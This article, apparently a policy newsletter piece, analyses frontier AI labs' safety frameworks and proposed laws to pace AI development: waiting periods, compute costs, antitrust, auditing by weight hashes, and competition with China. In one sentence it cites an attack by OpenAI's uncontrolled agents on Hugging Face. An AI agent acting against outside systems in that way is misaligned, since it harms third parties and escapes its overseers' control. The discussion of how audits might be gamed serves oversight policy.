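The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, announce the change to its safeguards, and judge that the change adds little to the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

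These clauses make some sense for misuse, because a lab protects the public less by withholding a dangerous model from criminals if they can already get an equivalent from another lab. The clauses make much less sense for accidents, because each lab's uncontrolled agents add a danger of their own. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, would have been just as harmful if another lab had been equally careless.

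Altman said in September that such frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and that labs now needed tools for safe development. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

A law that makes labs keep their promises may lead them to promise less. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document for that law alongside its voluntary policy, and takes this as a sign that labs can give the regulator one version and keep another "for real".

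### From an employees' letter to a draft law

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for slower AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Altman and other AI leaders said they supported pacing the advance of AI capabilities.

Amodei used the letter's phrase in his September essay, where he proposed three steps:

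1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An endorsement requires little of a lab, and none of the four gave up any compute.

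On 30 November Amodei turned the second step into five principles for legislation. The table combines accounts from Mynavi News and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and adds what each principle would mean for a lab's machines.

| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on the lab's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and public reports of serious incidents | Little |
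| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties; regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use | Machines from a blocked run need other work |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent experts | Little |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps build its successor | Research continues with the previous model |
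| Pacing | No training or deployment past a capability threshold without matching safety | No cap on capacity, but possibly less to run on it |

The law would cover only frontier companies. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, because the government could stop a model before it existed.

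Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal hours later. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and labs could raise those limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A lab would also have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that progress has to continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". Altman and Brockman say the company's September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI didn't know whether other labs were following comparable standards.

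Amodei and OpenAI both support thresholds but disagree about who should enforce them. Amodei wants Congress to make compliance mandatory because one lab that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI proposes standards shared among labs but doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

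### What changes when every lab has to wait

Amodei's waiting period would restrict research but not sales. A lab could sell its new model immediately and use the revenue to pay for its computers, while its researchers kept using the older model.

The progress it would lose depends on how much better the new model is at research.

| Length of wait | Progress lost if the new model makes research 10% faster | Progress lost if it makes research 50% faster |
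|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 6 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 9 days | 45 days |

Suppose a lab finishes three such models a year and is the only lab to observe a 60-day wait for each. In the first case, it falls 18 days further behind its rivals each year. In the second, it falls 90 days further behind, enough to use up a three-month lead. If its rivals also wait and their models improve at the same rate, every lab loses the same number of days and the gaps between them hardly change.

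The rule also causes more delay when models improve faster. This fits Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A shared delay to sales would strain a lab's finances more. In the earlier example, withholding a model cost a lab $50 million a month if it had no spare machines and $250 million if half its machines were idle. Suppose a lab that waits alone also loses $150 million a month in future business because some customers move to a rival and stay there.

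| | No spare machines | Half the machines idle |
|---|---|---|
| The lab holds back alone | $200 million | $400 million |
| Every lab holds back | $50 million | $250 million |
| Saving from the common rule | 75% | 38% |

The rule saves the lab $150 million in both cases, but this is a much smaller share of the cost when machines are idle. The actual saving could be even smaller, because a lab holding back alone might rent its idle machines to a rival for $50 million, reducing its cost to $350 million. If every lab held back at once, few would want to rent them.

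Labs can therefore accept a shared delay to sales most easily while they are short of compute. Much of the capacity they have ordered will arrive in 2027 or later, so a bill that Congress begins debating in January may not take effect until they have more capacity to put to use.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Google and Meta could withstand a long delay more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, because they can pay for their data centres with income from other businesses. Anthropic has far more cash than it owes in the coming year, but its plans for later payments depend on its revenue continuing to grow.

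The effect of a waiting period on the leading lab depends on how the law defines a "much more capable" model. If regulators compare each model with the best one in the industry, a lab that is behind can use its new model at once and catch up. If they compare it with the lab's own previous model, the labs behind have to wait as well. Amodei's published terms do not specify which comparison applies.

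In September he also suggested limiting the compute that labs use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds, according to Parekh, because they reward a lab for making its models safer. Thresholds also suit a company with some $900 billion of commitments. Parekh notes that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while thresholds would not.

A cap on research might not have hurt Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, when it was turning customers away. Training, research and internal use took about two-thirds of its compute spending. Halving that share would have freed a third of the total and roughly doubled the compute available for customers. Halving research compute alone would slow software progress by about 27%, according to the formula used earlier. If there were a glut of machines, the same cap would leave some of them idle.

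A rule that applied only in the United States would also affect the American lead over China. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American labs had to give up much of their compute. Because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, they would fall back less than the size of the cut suggests. Losing half its compute would set a lab back by one doubling, which takes about five months if capacity grows fivefold a year and nearly eight if it grows threefold.

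ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink the 6-to-7-month lead but probably not eliminate it. At threefold growth, that conclusion holds only if Chinese labs slow down too, as ChinaTalk expects. It also doubts that the revenue American labs lost would necessarily go to Chinese labs.

Countries without a frontier lab would get more time to repair their software before stronger models spread. They would also wait longer for the benefits of those models and have little say in American thresholds. Amodei intends his principles for states and other countries as well as Congress.

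### Competition law

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If labs agreed to release models later or buy less compute, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output.

If labs agreed with each other to restrict releases, good intentions might not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

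Labs can avoid most of this risk by acting separately or through the government. Each can adopt a waiting period by itself, as Anthropic has done with a 14-day period. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law, and if a law binds all the labs, they don't need a private agreement.

Altman said in September that labs did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before giving the public more confidence in them. He is right about auditors and safety cases, which a lab can introduce on its own. OpenAI's shared limits on capability carry more antitrust risk, because they could require competitors to agree on when each may build a better product.

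### Checking that rivals comply

In June Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. A conditional promise can still be useful if several labs make it, since each can then agree to wait without the risk of waiting alone. But they need a way to confirm that the condition has been met, because a lab will be reluctant to wait if it suspects that others are cheating.

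annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an auditor could check a waiting period. Whenever a lab saves a version of a model that it may want to use, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files it with the auditor. For a fixed number of days the lab may use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. If the auditor later finds the model at work, its fingerprint should match one that the lab filed long enough ago.

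This plan covers versions saved during training, which Anthropic's 14-day rule appears to leave out. It also blocks almost all internal use during the wait, while Amodei would block only work on future models. The stricter rule is easier to check because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a job was research or security work. Training could continue during the wait, because annawang fears that if training had to stop, labs would save fewer versions for testing and better methods would accumulate in the meantime.

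The fingerprint can't reveal a model that the lab never filed. To find one, an auditor needs records of what runs on the lab's machines, or evaluators with enough access to notice it.

Thresholds require a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, together with other tests, and has published its own figures over time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to reporting that Diario TI cites, OpenAI calculates the figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An auditor could run the same test on every lab's models, using text that none of the labs had seen.

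Audits can also become a formality. thezvi supports independently audited risk reports but can't see how to specify one that would be hard for a determined lab to game.

### China and the president

The day after Amodei's September essay, President Trump said that a slowdown was unnecessary and would endanger America's lead over China, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. A federal bill needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January, but they would still need his agreement or many Republican votes.

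Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

He responds to the argument about China by saying that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that Washington has other ways to slow Chinese labs. He supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and related technology. Lawmakers were negotiating to add them to defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If the controls work, Chinese labs will have less compute to take advantage of the extra time that American precautions give them.

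Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety research will take. A wait of 60 to 90 days is reasonable if that research needs only a year or two, but far too short if it needs as long as Lifland expects.

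Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules for labs that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents write them and shut others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the evaluators and safety groups who would do the checking have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders.

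The first charge is weak for small companies, because the law would exempt them. It is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier, which would have to meet the full requirements after its older rivals had built up customers and revenue. But a company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford an audit. Amodei's waiting period would also slow progress most at labs whose new models improved research the most.

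The objection about officials has some merit after the Commerce Department's June order, which took Fable 5 off the market without a detailed explanation. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions but leaves the details to lawmakers.

Hot Air's objection is harder to dismiss, because a lab that chooses its own evaluators can favour sympathetic ones. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that METR doesn't simply do what the company wants. Congress could reduce the risk by having the government choose and pay the evaluators, as it does with the bank supervisors Amodei takes as his model.

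### What the labs have accepted so far

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, thezvi reports in *AI #197*. Neither company has promised to stop buying compute if the evaluators find a problem.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

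These measures concern how labs develop and supervise their models. None of the reported terms limits how much compute a company may order, own or use for research. After signing the accord, Anthropic disclosed its $895 billion of commitments in an amended prospectus on 2 November. Later that month, OpenAI said it would keep investing in capacity.
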